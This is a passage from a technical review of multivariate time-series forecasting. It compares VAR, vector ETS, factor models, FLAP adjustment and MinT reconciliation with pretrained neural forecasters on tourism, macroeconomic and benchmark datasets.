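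Chen and colleagues tested the new models on the Walmart data from M5. They added up the monthly sales of each department in each store, which gave 70 series of 63 months. They dropped one series that had no others in its group and divided the remaining 69 into 11 groups of two to ten series. Seven of the groups were seasonal. They kept the last 12 months for testing and fitted each model first to all 51 earlier months and then to only the last 24 of those.

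The table shows the median of each method's mean absolute error relative to the naïve forecast's, so values below 1 are better than naïve.

| Training data | Method | All series | Seasonal | Non-seasonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 months | Separate ETS | 0.957 | 0.924 | 1.015 |
| 51 months | Vector ETS | 0.934 | 0.888 | 1.029 |
| 24 months | Separate ETS | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.997 |
| 24 months | Vector ETS | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

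The vector models did better in every case except non-seasonal series with the longer history. The comparison is cleaner than most because both methods used the same kinds of component for each series and differed mainly in what the series shared, but it used only one forecast origin. The gains were small, at 2.6% overall with 24 months of history and 2.4% with 51. For seasonal series, the gain was smaller with the short history (2.9% against 3.9%), although Chen and colleagues expected sharing to help more with short histories.

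For six of the seven seasonal groups, the model selected by the information criterion had common smoothing weights and a common initial seasonal pattern, but the patterns could then develop separately. Only the seventh group's model had a fully common seasonal component. This agrees with the researchers' simulations, in which common components were often too restrictive. Of the four non-seasonal groups, three shared at least the weight for the level and one shared nothing.

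In nearly all the chosen models, a surprise in one series had no direct effect on the forecasts of another. The gain came from estimating fewer parameters rather than from Granger causality between the series. Chen and colleagues didn't include a VAR, which would hardly have been possible with 24 months of data. A one-lag VAR on eight series with monthly dummies would have had 20 coefficients per equation to estimate from 23 usable months.

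The vector models' prediction intervals worked less well on short histories. With 51 months of data, their 95% intervals contained 94.7% of outcomes, compared with 93.7% for separate ETS models, and were slightly narrower. With 24 months, they contained 97.0% of outcomes, compared with 88.6% for separate ETS, but were about six times as wide.

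## A 70-series simulation, and forecasts that are adjusted afterwards

When a VAR forecasts badly on real data, the series may be of little use for predicting one another, or the sample may be too short to estimate the links between them. A simulation can distinguish these explanations because the researcher knows the data-generating process. Yang and colleagues simulated 70 series, nearly as many as there are Australian tourism regions.

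The simulation generated 220 samples of 400 observations each from a VAR with three lags and independent errors of variance 1. Forecasts ran from 1 to 12 steps ahead. They came from the true VAR with its actual coefficients, a VAR with the correct three lags but estimated coefficients, `auto.arima()` applied to each series separately, and a dynamic factor model.

The factor model uses principal components to condense the 70 series into a few factors $F_t$, each a weighted sum of all the series. It then regresses each series' value $h$ steps ahead on recent factors and on the series' own recent values:

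$$\hat y_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_{hj}'F_{t-j+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{s}\gamma_{hj}\,y_{t-j+1}.$$

BIC selected the number of factors (up to six) and lags (up to three). The largest version has 22 coefficients per equation, compared with 211 in the VAR.

The true VAR had the lowest MSE and the estimated VAR came second. The gap between them grew with the horizon because iterating a VAR compounds the errors in its coefficients. The factor model had a lower MSE than ARIMA at all three horizons Yang and colleagues report (1, 6 and 12 steps). ARIMA's MSE rose with the horizon, while the factor model's hardly changed. They attribute part of this difference to the factor model's direct forecasts, so its advantage over ARIMA doesn't come only from using the other series.

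### How far the design favours a VAR

The simulation's "true" coefficients are estimates from a VAR that Yang and colleagues fitted to the first 70 tourism series. Each equation has 211 coefficients, and the 264 months of data give at most 261 usable observations to estimate them. The paper mentions no shrinkage, and the standard VAR routine in tsDyn, the R package they used, is least squares. With this many observations, a least-squares VAR fitted to 70 series of pure noise would explain about 81% of each series' variance in the sample. Any such chance patterns in the tourism data become real effects of one series on another in the simulated data.

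Seasonality may add to this. Australian ski regions are busiest in winter and beach regions in summer, so a VAR without seasonal terms can capture the seasonal pattern by using a busy month in one region to predict a busy month in another.

The units could matter even more. Suppose a typical monthly error is 100,000 visitor nights in a large region and 5,000 in a small one, and the small region has a coefficient of 4 in the large region's equation. A typical error in the small region then changes the large region's figure by 20,000 nights, a fifth of the large region's typical error. In the simulation all errors have variance 1, so the same coefficient would change the large region's figure by four times its typical error. Rescaling the series before fitting the VAR would avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

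The size of the errors suggests that something like this happened. The true VAR has a one-step MSE of 1 by construction, but the MSE scale on Yang and colleagues' chart runs to 90. Gaps are far smaller in the real comparisons of joint and separate models, where a 25% difference in MSE is a good result.

The estimated VAR also had advantages that a forecaster wouldn't have: the right series, the right number of lags and 400 observations. By the regression formula for estimation error, its one-step MSE would be about 2.1 times the true VAR's with 400 observations, but about 5.3 times with the 264 months of the actual tourism data. Automatic lag selection would have been unreliable too. With 70 series and 400 observations, AIC would on average favor three lags over two even if the third were useless, while BIC would add the third only if it cut each series' true error variance by about half.

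The simulation therefore shows that a very large VAR can beat separate ARIMA models if the links between series are strong and stable enough. It isn't evidence that tourism regions have such links.

### Forecasting combinations of the series

Yang and colleagues designed the simulation to test a way of improving forecasts after the models have produced them. Their method, forecast linear augmented projection (FLAP), has three steps:

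1. Form new series, called components, that are weighted sums of the original ones: $\mathbf{c}_t = \Phi\mathbf{y}_t$. The weights in $\Phi$ can come from principal components or even from random numbers.
2. Forecast the original series and the components. The forecasts can come from any model, including separate ARIMA or ETS models.
3. Adjust all the forecasts so that the component forecasts equal the same weighted sums of the series forecasts.

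If $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ stacks the forecasts of the series and then the components, the adjusted forecasts are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = \left[I - WC'(CWC')^{-1}C\right]\hat{\mathbf{z}}, \qquad C = [-\Phi \;\; I],$$

where $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. The product $C\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ measures how far each component forecast is from the value implied by the series forecasts. The rest of the formula divides these discrepancies among the forecasts.

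For example, suppose the forecasts for two tourism regions are 100 and 60, and a separate model forecasts their total as 166. The discrepancy is 6. If the three forecast errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the method adds 2 to each region and subtracts 2 from the total, which gives 102, 62 and 164. The error variance of each regional forecast falls by a third.

Nobody has added any data, so it may seem odd that the forecasts improve. The earlier worked example shows where the extra information comes from. In that system, $y_1$ depends on last month's $y_1$ and $y_2$, both with a coefficient of 0.5, and $y_2$ is pure noise. The separate forecasts are $0.5y_{1,t}$ for the first series and 0 for the second, and the first has an MSE of 1.25. Now add the total, $c_t = y_{1,t} + y_{2,t}$, as a component. Adding the two equations gives

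$$c_t = 0.5c_{t-1} + e_{1,t} + e_{2,t},$$

so the total is a first-order autoregression, and its forecast is $0.5y_{1,t} + 0.5y_{2,t}$. This differs from the sum of the separate forecasts by $0.5y_{2,t}$, exactly the term missing from the forecast of $y_1$. The discrepancy is correlated with the errors in the $y_1$ forecast and with neither of the others, so the formula assigns all of it to $y_1$. The adjusted forecast is $0.5y_{1,t} + 0.5y_{2,t}$, with an MSE of 1.00.

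Three single-series models and a covariance matrix reproduced the VAR forecast, so FLAP is a joint method even when every model in it is univariate. The cross-series information enters through the components and $W$ rather than through lag coefficients.

The same reasoning explains why FLAP can't improve the true VAR. The error in the best possible forecast is uncorrelated with everything known at the forecast date, including the discrepancies, so they can't be used to reduce it. An estimated VAR doesn't quite meet this condition, because its coefficient errors also depend on past data. But in the simulation FLAP didn't improve the estimated VAR either, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly reduces errors from using the wrong model.

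### Halving the error variance, in theory

Yang and colleagues give an example with a much larger gain. Suppose the base forecasts for $m$ series and $p$ components have uncorrelated errors, each with variance 1, and the components' weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The total error variance of the series forecasts then falls from $m$ to $m - p/2$. With $m$ components, the error variance of every series halves.

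This happens because $m$ such components provide a second forecast of every series. Its errors are independent of the first forecast's errors and have the same variance, so the average of the two forecasts has half the error variance of either one.

As they acknowledge, real errors rarely look like this. A storm that keeps visitors away from a region next month adds the same error to the forecast for the region and the forecast for any component that includes it, so averaging the two doesn't reduce that error. The adjustment can reduce only the part of the error that was predictable but that the base models missed, and for linear models it can't do better than the best joint linear forecast from the same data.

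They also prove that if $W$ is known, adding components never increases the error variance of any series. In practice, forecasters have to estimate $W$. With 70 series and 300 components, it has 68,635 distinct entries, more than four times the number of coefficients in the three-lag VAR. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the models' errors in the training data and apply shrinkage, which pulls the correlations towards zero and the variances towards their median. Estimation is still a problem, but errors in $W$ affect only the size of the adjustments made to the base forecasts.

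### What the adjustment did in the simulation

The table gives average ranks by MSE among 13 methods, 11 of which were versions of FLAP. The ranking didn't include the VARs.

| Method | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 13.00 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| ARIMA with 70 principal components | 10.90 | 11.49 | 11.83 |
| ARIMA with 300 random components | 3.00 | 3.27 | 4.94 |
| Factor model | 10.99 | 10.07 | 5.71 |
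| Factor model with 70 principal components | 7.57 | 7.19 | 2.57 |
| Factor model with 70 principal and 230 random components | 3.39 | 1.94 | 1.00 |

Unadjusted ARIMA had an average rank of 13.00, meaning it was the worst method for all 70 series at all three horizons. Adjusting its one-step forecasts with 70 principal components made them as accurate as those of the unadjusted factor model. With 300 components, adjusted forecasts had the same one-step MSE whether the base model was ARIMA or the factor model, but at 12 steps the factor model was still more accurate.

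Part of this convergence comes from the design, because ARIMA models forecast the components in both cases. With 300 components and 70 series, most of the forecasts going into the adjustment were the same whichever base model Yang and colleagues used.

### Tourism and macroeconomic data

Yang and colleagues used `ets()` on real tourism data for all 77 regions and for the components, with the 169 forecast origins described earlier. Unadjusted ETS ranked last at 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. One or two principal components were enough to improve the ranks by a statistically significant amount, although the test treats related regions as independent. The best results came from using all 77 principal components, with or without another 123 random ones. Random components alone did significantly worse than principal components, unlike in the simulation.

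This suggests that past values from some regions help to predict others, at least a little. The one- and two-component results are the strongest evidence, because a few broad movements in Australian tourism are a more plausible source of information than thousands of links between regions. However, the test included no VAR, so it can't confirm the simulation's ranking. For most of the evaluation, there were too few months to estimate a three-lag VAR on 77 regions by least squares. Even at the last origin, the regression formula gives an MSE about 15 times the error variance.

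The second data set was FRED-MD, with 122 monthly US series from January 1959 to September 2023. The first training window had 300 months, and there were 466 forecasts at each horizon. ARIMA had a lower MSE than the factor model at 1, 6 and 12 months, the reverse of the simulation result. Its average rank was also better at all three horizons, and the difference was significant at six months.

The links between real macroeconomic series are probably weaker than those in the simulation, or less stable over six decades, which could explain the reversal. A shortage of data doesn't explain it, because the training windows grew from 300 to 765 months and most were longer than the simulated samples. Differences in data preparation don't obviously explain it either. Yang and colleagues removed extreme values and filled the gaps using an eight-factor model, apparently once for the whole data set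 before splitting it. This lets some future information into the training data, but if that favours either method, it should be the factor model.

FLAP with principal components again ranked best, significantly ahead of ARIMA at 1 and 6 months. But with only a few components, the adjustment made the 6- and 12-month forecasts worse. Adding random components after the 122 principal ones also increased the errors, because each addition makes $W$ harder to estimate. A forecaster would have to choose the number of components by rolling-origin evaluation, which makes the method less convenient.

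### Which combinations are worth forecasting

Principal components are the weighted sums with the largest variance, but a component with a large variance isn't necessarily useful. In the worked example, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uncorrelated in the same month and have different variances, so their principal components are the two series themselves, and forecasting those again adds nothing. The total and the difference, $y_1 - y_2$, each have a variance of 2.67, but adding the total cuts the MSE for $y_1$ from 1.25 to 1.00, while adding the difference cuts it only to 1.24.

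In *REGAIN*, Li, Hu and Kang (2026) propose choosing components by how much they reduce the errors of the final, adjusted forecasts on held-out data. They note that a component can be easy to forecast but useless if its forecast errors only repeat those of the original series. A less predictable component may help more if it adds information that the other forecasts lack. They use pretrained forecasting models without retraining them, so that any change in accuracy comes from the components. They report that components chosen this way can improve forecasts of air pollution in Beijing and of Australian tourism.

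The drawback is another layer of automatic selection. A search over many combinations can find some that helped in the held-out period by luck, especially if that period is short. Li and colleagues screen each new component on held-out forecast origins to guard against this.

### Forecasts that have to add up

Tourist boards often need forecasts for regions, states and the whole country, and the regional forecasts should add up to the national one. Fitting a separate ARIMA or ETS model to each series doesn't ensure this. Forecast reconciliation adjusts these base forecasts so that they add up.

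The two-region example above is a small hierarchy. Bottom-up forecasting would keep the regional forecasts of 100 and 60 and replace the total with 160. Top-down forecasting would keep the total of 166 and divide it in the same proportion, giving regional forecasts of 103.75 and 62.25. Each approach discards a forecast that may contain useful information.

The method known as MinT (minimum trace), which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman published in 2019, uses all the forecasts. If $S$ is the matrix that adds up the lowest-level series to form every series in the hierarchy, the reconciled forecasts are

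$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{y}}.$$

This is FLAP's projection written differently, and it gives 102, 62 and 164 in the example. Among adjustments that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, it minimises the sum of the error variances. The methods differ in their components, which in a hierarchy are totals that somebody needs and in FLAP are artificial series that the forecaster discards afterwards.

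*Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) adapted the original MinT simulations, which used 60 to 300 observations per series, to series of 15, 30 or 60. These totals include the last four or eight observations, which were held out for testing, so the shortest training samples had 11. The paper compared `auto.arima()`, `ets()` and Gaussian process regression, a method that forecasts from the similarity between data points.

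In the main design, each of the eight lowest-level series follows its own ARIMA process, and the errors are correlated across series in the same period. ARIMA and ETS were both more accurate than Gaussian process regression. MinT then reduced the average RMSE by 9.1% for ARIMA and 5.2% for ETS. Poor base forecasts leave more room for improvement, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that ARIMA ended up more accurate.

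A VAR would have gained little from modelling these series together, because no lowest-level series Granger-causes another. The correlation between the errors still helps with reconciliation, where it determines how to share out the discrepancies.

In a second design, with extra errors that cancel out when the series are summed, ETS was slightly more accurate than ARIMA, especially with 15 observations. In a third design, with quarterly seasonality, both methods did worse than Gaussian process regression. Steinmeister and Pauly think ARIMA and ETS failed to identify the seasonal pattern from so few observations. This is likely, because with 11 observations AICc would not select a seasonal ETS model over a level-only one unless the seasonal model cut the error variance in the training data by about 98%. MinT reduced the RMSE of the seasonal ARIMA forecasts by 20.7% on average, compared with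 2.6% for ETS.

MinT has the same weakness as FLAP when the covariance matrix is large. In a hierarchy of 510 series with at most 90 observations each, it increased the average RMSE by 2.2% for ARIMA and 0.7% for ETS. At the lowest level, the increases were 10.5% for ARIMA and 7.5% for ETS. Steinmeister and Pauly's alternative reconciles one small branch of the hierarchy at a time and repeats until the forecasts converge, so it needs only small covariance matrices. This method reduced the RMSE in this hierarchy by about 4% for both models.

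None of their base models was a VAR. A VAR for the lowest-level series produces forecasts that add up, since the forecast of a total is the sum of the forecasts of its parts. If the VAR is correct and its coefficients are known, reconciling its forecasts with separate forecasts of the totals can't help, for the same reason that FLAP couldn't improve the true VAR. Reconciliation could help when the coefficients are estimated, although the FLAP simulation found no such gain.

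### A ranking that changed after reconciliation

Steinmeister and Pauly also forecast monthly semiconductor sales in 110 product categories, one month ahead, from January 2018 to August 2023. The table gives the average RMSE in millions of dollars at each level of the hierarchy. The MinT figures are the base figures adjusted by Steinmeister and Pauly's percentage changes.

| Level | ARIMA | ETS | ARIMA with MinT | ETS with MinT |
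|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total market | 1,719 | 2,063 | 1,772 | 1,929 |
| 1 | 803 | 960 | 833 | 910 |
| 2 | 338 | 335 | 308 | 327 |
| 3 | 256 | 260 | 238 | 248 |
| 4 | 89 | 88 | 81 | 83 |
| 5 (most detailed) | 75 | 73 | 68 | 70 |

Across all the series, the average RMSE of the ETS base forecasts was 11% higher than ARIMA's. Most of that gap came from the two highest levels, where sales are largest and ETS errors were about 20% higher. At levels 2, 4 and 5, ETS was slightly more accurate.

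After MinT reconciliation, ARIMA was more accurate than ETS at every level. Reconciliation cut ARIMA's errors by 7% to 10% at the four lower levels, compared with 2% to 5% for ETS, but made ARIMA's forecasts for the two highest levels 3% to 4% worse. ARIMA probably gained more at the lower levels because its relatively good forecasts of the large aggregates could correct the detailed ones. The most accurate base forecasts for a single product category may therefore not be the best ones to reconcile, so a choice between ARIMA and ETS for a hierarchy is better based on their accuracy after reconciliation.

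### ETS and ARIMA inside a factor method

Factor methods also need a way to forecast the factors, often a single-series model. Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026), in *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, forecast death rates by age for men and women in Japan's 47 prefectures. They separate the average patterns for each prefecture and sex from the changes over time, then summarise those changes with common factors. Their selection rule gave one factor for each sex, so for each sex a single forecast series determines the forecast changes in all 47 prefectures. They forecast 1 to 10 years ahead, starting with data from 1975 to 2013 and adding a year at a time up to 2023.

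They conclude that ETS forecasts the factors better than ARIMA. Their tables don't support this for their own method, because the ETS and ARIMA errors are identical to four decimal places at all ten horizons, for both sexes and both error measures. Such a close match is hard to believe, since the two programs usually chose models with different long-run trends and the prediction intervals differ. One table may repeat the other's columns by mistake.

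The figures do differ for an earlier method they used as a benchmark. This method also removes average patterns first, but then models each prefecture's remaining changes with principal components of the male and female curves. The table shows its RMSE in deaths per 1,000 people.

| Years ahead | Women, ETS | Women, ARIMA | Men, ETS | Men, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
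| 5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Average, 1–10 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

One year ahead, ETS errors are 9% lower than ARIMA errors for women and 2% lower for men. Ten years ahead, they are 40% and 33% lower. The difference may be due to the trends in the selected models. For this benchmark, `ets()` chose a damped trend in 74% of cases, so the forecast decline in mortality gradually levelled off. The most common ARIMA choice, in 56% of cases, was an ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift, which continues the decline at a constant rate. ARIMA can also represent a damped trend, so the gap probably reflects automatic selection more than a limit of the model family. The ten-year figures also come from a single forecast origin, 2013, and are measured against 2023, soon after the pandemic disrupted the long decline in death rates.

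## Benchmarks that run these models beside neural and pretrained forecasters

Machine-learning researchers test new forecasting methods on large public benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks include ARIMA or ETS for reference, but few include a VAR. Some of the datasets contain dozens of related series with thousands of observations each, so a joint model should have much less estimation error there than on 100 quarters of economic data.

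These benchmarks include neural networks fitted to the training part of each dataset and pretrained networks, which a developer has trained once on a huge collection of series. Users give a pretrained network the history of a new series and get forecasts without fitting anything.

### VAR in the TFB benchmark

In *TFB*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared a VAR with a linear regression and 12 neural methods on 25 multivariate datasets. They argue that earlier studies had left out traditional methods on the untested assumption that they couldn't compete. The forecasts run 24 to 60 steps ahead on seven datasets and 96 to 720 steps ahead on the other 18, so even the shortest horizon has twice as many steps as a 12-month forecast of monthly data.

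The table gives mean absolute errors on normalised data at the shortest horizon for ten of the datasets.

| Dataset | Series | Observations | Steps ahead | VAR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ shares (daily) | 5 | 1,244 | 24 | 0.462 | 0.522 |
| NYSE shares (daily) | 5 | 1,243 | 24 | 0.279 | 0.283 |
| Wind power (15 minutes) | 7 | 48,673 | 96 | 0.620 | 0.583 |
| Influenza-like illness (weekly) | 7 | 966 | 24 | 1.012 | 0.835 |
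| PEMS04 road traffic (5 minutes) | 307 | 16,992 | 96 | 0.313 | 0.224 |
| ETTh1 electricity (hourly) | 7 | 14,400 | 96 | 0.708 | 0.392 |
| FRED-MD (monthly) | 107 | 728 | 24 | 44.5 | 0.931 |
| Wike2000 web data (daily) | 2,000 | 792 | 24 | 5.62 | 1.02 |
| Covid-19 (daily) | 948 | 1,392 | 24 | 7.06 | 0.042 |
| ZafNoo nature data (30 minutes) | 11 | 19,225 | 96 | 10²²⁹ | 0.401 |

VAR beat all 12 neural methods on NASDAQ at 24 days. Among the other 99 combinations of dataset and horizon, it had the lowest absolute error only on NASDAQ at 36 days and NYSE at 24 days. On NASDAQ it fell to sixth of the 14 methods at 48 days and eighth at 60. The NASDAQ test period has about 249 days, enough for only ten non-overlapping 24-day forecasts. The comparison also lacks a naïve forecast, the natural benchmark for share prices.

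VAR fails for different reasons on different datasets. A one-lag VAR on the 2,000 web series has 2,001 coefficients per equation and at most 791 days of data, so least squares has no unique solution. For Covid-19, each equation has 949 coefficients and barely more observations than that. ZafNoo has only 11 series and about 13,000 training observations, so estimation error can't explain its result. Its forecasts must have grown more than 200-fold per step on average to reach an error of 10²²⁹ within 96 steps. This seems more likely to be a numerical fault, perhaps caused by two nearly identical columns in the data, than a property of VARs.

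The VAR's accuracy on FRED-MD could depend heavily on the number of lags, but Qiu and colleagues don't state how many it had or how they chose them. Their general rule was to start from the settings in each method's original paper, try up to eight sets and keep the best result. With 509 months of training data and 107 series, the regression formula used earlier for estimation error gives a one-step MSE factor of 1.27 for one lag and 6.7 for four. With five lags, each equation would have more coefficients than there are months. Qiu and colleagues also rate FRED-MD as the dataset with the strongest trend, which makes an undifferenced VAR risky. We can infer little from this result about the Bayesian VARs that economists use on such data, because those models apply shrinkage.

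A VAR can be very hard to beat when there are few series and their dynamics are simple. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) compared VAR with three neural methods and an "oracle" that knows the data-generating process. VAR matched or came close to the oracle on all three datasets. One neural method, TiDE, was slightly better than VAR on one dataset when forecasting five steps ahead.

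Qiu and colleagues ran ARIMA and ETS only in a separate test on 8,068 single series, with horizons of 6 to 48 steps, so TFB does not compare them with VAR on the same data. Weighting the published averages by the number of series gives a MASE of 2.01 for ARIMA and 2.53 for ETS. Nearly all of that gap comes from seasonal series, where ARIMA scored 2.83 and ETS 4.09. On non-seasonal series, ARIMA scored 1.50 and ETS 1.54, close to the 1.48 of TimesNet, the best neural method.

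The short input may be one reason for the poor seasonal result. Qiu and colleagues set the look-back window to 1.25 times the horizon, or about 22 months for an 18-month forecast. If they applied this limit to ETS as well as to the neural methods, ETS had less than two years of data to estimate 12 monthly effects from.

### ARIMA and ETS on GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) assembles 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets. It tests automatic ARIMA and ETS but not VAR, even though eight of the datasets are multivariate and the paper lists VAR among the most widely used statistical models.

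The table shows each model's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) relative to that of the seasonal naïve forecast. CRPS measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution, not just its centre, and lower is better. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are pretrained models from Amazon, Google and Salesforce. PatchTST is a neural network trained on each dataset.

| Tasks | Steps ahead | ARIMA | Best model |
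|---|---|---|---|
| All short-horizon tasks | 6–60 | 0.778 | 0.586 (Chronos) |
| All medium-horizon tasks | 480–600 | 0.863 | 0.519 (PatchTST) |
| All long-horizon tasks | 720–900 | 0.843 | 0.437 (PatchTST) |
| Monthly data | 12–18 | 0.766 | 0.738 (TimesFM) |
| Quarterly data | 8 | 0.823 | 0.788 (Moirai) |

The best model's error was 25% below ARIMA's on the short-horizon tasks and 48% below it on the long-horizon ones. But the gap was only about 4% on monthly and quarterly data, and in the main results ARIMA had the lowest median percentage error of any method on monthly data. The monthly and quarterly results come from few datasets, and most of the series are from the M4 competition. The pretrained models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably better.

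*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports more recent GIFT-Eval ranks from a comparison that includes eight neural networks. Automatic ARIMA had an average rank of 8.6 and automatic ETS 10.9, and ARIMA ranked ahead in all seven subject areas. Both did best on economic, financial and healthcare data. In the Monash archive's M4 results, by contrast, ETS usually had the lower mean error. But many GIFT-Eval tasks use hourly or more frequent data, and GIFT-Eval ranks depend on forecast distributions as well as point forecasts.

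### fev-bench and its leaderboard

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 models on 100 tasks, 35 of them multivariate. Its skill score is the average percentage reduction in error relative to the seasonal naïve forecast. The paper calculates this score for point forecasts, using MASE, and for forecast distributions, using a scaled quantile loss.

| Model | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, distributions |
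|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Combination of single-series statistical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| Automatic ETS | 2.3% | −26.8% |

On average, Chronos-2's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was 27% lower than ARIMA's. By September 2026, the public leaderboard had 29 methods. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top five were TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0, all pretrained.

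ETS scores 2.3% on point forecasts but −26.8% on distribution forecasts, and a few tasks may be responsible for the drop. ETS beat the other methods in about 33% of comparisons on both measures. Shchur and colleagues cap each error at 100 times that of the seasonal naïve forecast, and about six tasks at that cap would be enough to explain the difference. The low distribution score matters little to someone who needs only point forecasts.

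Fev-bench doesn't include a VAR either, though some of its datasets would suit one. Fifteen tasks use measurements from cloud computing systems, with 21 to 100 series and at least 5,231 observations of each. By the regression formula, estimation error would raise the one-step MSE of a one-lag VAR on 100 such series by only about 2%. A VAR's accuracy on these tasks would show whether the series help predict one another when estimation error is small. Without a VAR, these benchmarks can't show whether the pretrained models' lead over ARIMA would also hold against a well-specified joint linear model.

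The fev-bench benchmark includes 89 quarterly series on Australian tourism, but it defines each as a separate single-series forecast, so they aren't part of its test of joint modelling.

### Pretrained models with and without the other series

A pretrained model can avoid part of a VAR's difficulty because it doesn't have to estimate new coefficients for every system. *Chronos-2* (2025) describes a network that alternates between time attention, which combines information from different dates within one series, and group attention, which combines information from different series at the same date. The user decides which series belong to a group. A later paper on the model, *Chronos-2* (2026), explains that changing the group labels switches it between single-series and joint forecasting. The weights stay the same, so comparing the two modes is a cleaner test of the other series' value than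 comparing ARIMA with VAR, which also changes the form of the model.

Shchur and colleagues made this comparison on the 35 multivariate tasks, using the distribution score:

| Model | Each series alone | All series together | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1.3% |
| Toto-1.0 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |

They call these gains modest, but only seven of the 35 tasks have horizons of 12 steps or fewer, and 17 come from cloud computing. The average gain over forecasts of up to 288 steps could be small even if the gain in the first few steps is useful. In the earlier stationary example, a VAR's 20% lead at one step had almost disappeared by the third.

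The settings for Chronos-2 may also matter. Shchur and colleagues list it with cross-learning switched on, which lets it share information among separate series. If they left this on for the single-series mode, the model could still draw on the other series, and the test would understate the value of those series. The similar result for Toto suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *Chronos-2* (2025) notes that good multivariate pretraining data are scarce, so the models may not have learned to use related series well.

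Covariates, such as prices, promotions or the weather, helped much more, cutting Chronos-2's error by about 10% on 42 tasks. However, many of these tasks supply the covariates' future values, which a VAR would have to forecast, as in the earlier example of tourism demand and income.

TFB offers some evidence in favour of joint modelling. Qiu and colleagues compared PatchTST, which forecasts each series from its own past, with Crossformer, which also uses the other series. Crossformer did better on datasets with strongly correlated series. On the PEMS04 traffic data, its absolute error was 20% lower than PatchTST's at 96 steps, or eight hours. Congestion spreads from one road sensor to the next, so delayed effects between series are plausible. But on FRED-MD, Crossformer's error was more than three times PatchTST's. The two networks also differ in other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed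 only to using the other series.

### Pretrained models and Bayesian VARs

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) compares pretrained models with Bayesian VARs, a stronger joint baseline than the plain VAR in TFB. Its "language models" include Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, which are trained on time series. The table gives the median error across the series in each group, relative to a common benchmark, so values below 1 mean smaller errors than the benchmark's.

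| Group | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos | TimesFM | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and exchange rates | 1.009 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 1.105 | 1.032 |
| Labour market | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Money and credit | 1.006 | 1.009 | 0.988 | 1.013 | 1.000 |
| Output and income | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 1.004 |

The original Chronos forecasts each series using only its own past, but it had a lower median error than the Bayesian VAR in all four groups. The largest difference was under 2%. For a typical series, then, neither a pretrained network nor information from other series improved much on the benchmark.

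Gains for some series were larger than the medians. In the labour market group, the Bayesian VAR's error was at best 26% below the benchmark's, compared with 23% for Chronos. This resembles Bagshaw's finding that joint models greatly improved forecasts of unemployment but helped very little with some other series.

Because US macroeconomic data are public, a pretrained model may have been trained on the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. *MACROCAST* tries to prevent this for its own model. At each forecast date, it retrains the model on artificial series generated by econometric models, which it estimates only from data published by then. It uses the public versions of Chronos-2 and Moirai unchanged, so they lack this protection. *MACROCAST* also tunes the Bayesian VAR's shrinkage to the data instead of fixing it in advance, which makes the comparison fairer to the VAR than many others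 are.

### How fair are the statistical baselines?

To avoid long runtimes, Shchur and colleagues gave ARIMA and ETS only the last 1,000 observations and allowed seasonal cycles of at most 200 steps. In five-minute data, 1,000 observations cover only three and a half days, and a daily cycle is 288 steps long. ARIMA therefore couldn't model the daily pattern as a seasonal cycle in the 13 tasks with one-minute or five-minute data. The 1,000-observation limit doesn't affect the monthly, quarterly and yearly tasks, because those series are shorter.

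They also stopped any model that took more than six hours on a task and gave it the seasonal naïve score for that task. This happened to ARIMA on four tasks and to ETS on three. Leaving out those four tasks would raise ARIMA's skill on point forecasts only from 11.6% to about 12%, so the time limit explains very little of its gap with Chronos-2.

Long horizons count for more than short ones in fev-bench, because 28 tasks have horizons of 96 steps or more and only 21 have horizons of 12 or fewer. Shchur and colleagues say they chose horizons that reflect real needs, such as a week of hourly electricity demand. When they recalculated the scores with equal weight for each data frequency, the ranking was almost unchanged, but the statistical methods did better. The combination's error on distributions fell from 50% above that of Chronos-2 to 37% above it. Its win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%,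 which moved it ahead of the best neural network trained on each dataset.

A VAR adds little at the long horizons in TFB. On the hourly electricity data in the earlier table, its MSE was 0.92 at 96 hours and about 1.06 at 336 and 720 hours. The data are scaled to have a variance of about 1, so forecasting the mean every time would score roughly the same. The neural methods could still predict the daily cycle, and a VAR with seasonal terms might have done so too. The result is almost no evidence of a VAR's accuracy one hour ahead.

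Very short histories also favour pretrained models, but this advantage is legitimate because anyone forecasting from a short history would benefit from it too. The Australian tourism series in fev-bench have 36 quarters, and two separate eight-quarter test periods would leave only 20 for the first forecast. ARIMA and ETS must estimate their parameters from those 20 values, while a pretrained model has already been trained on other series.

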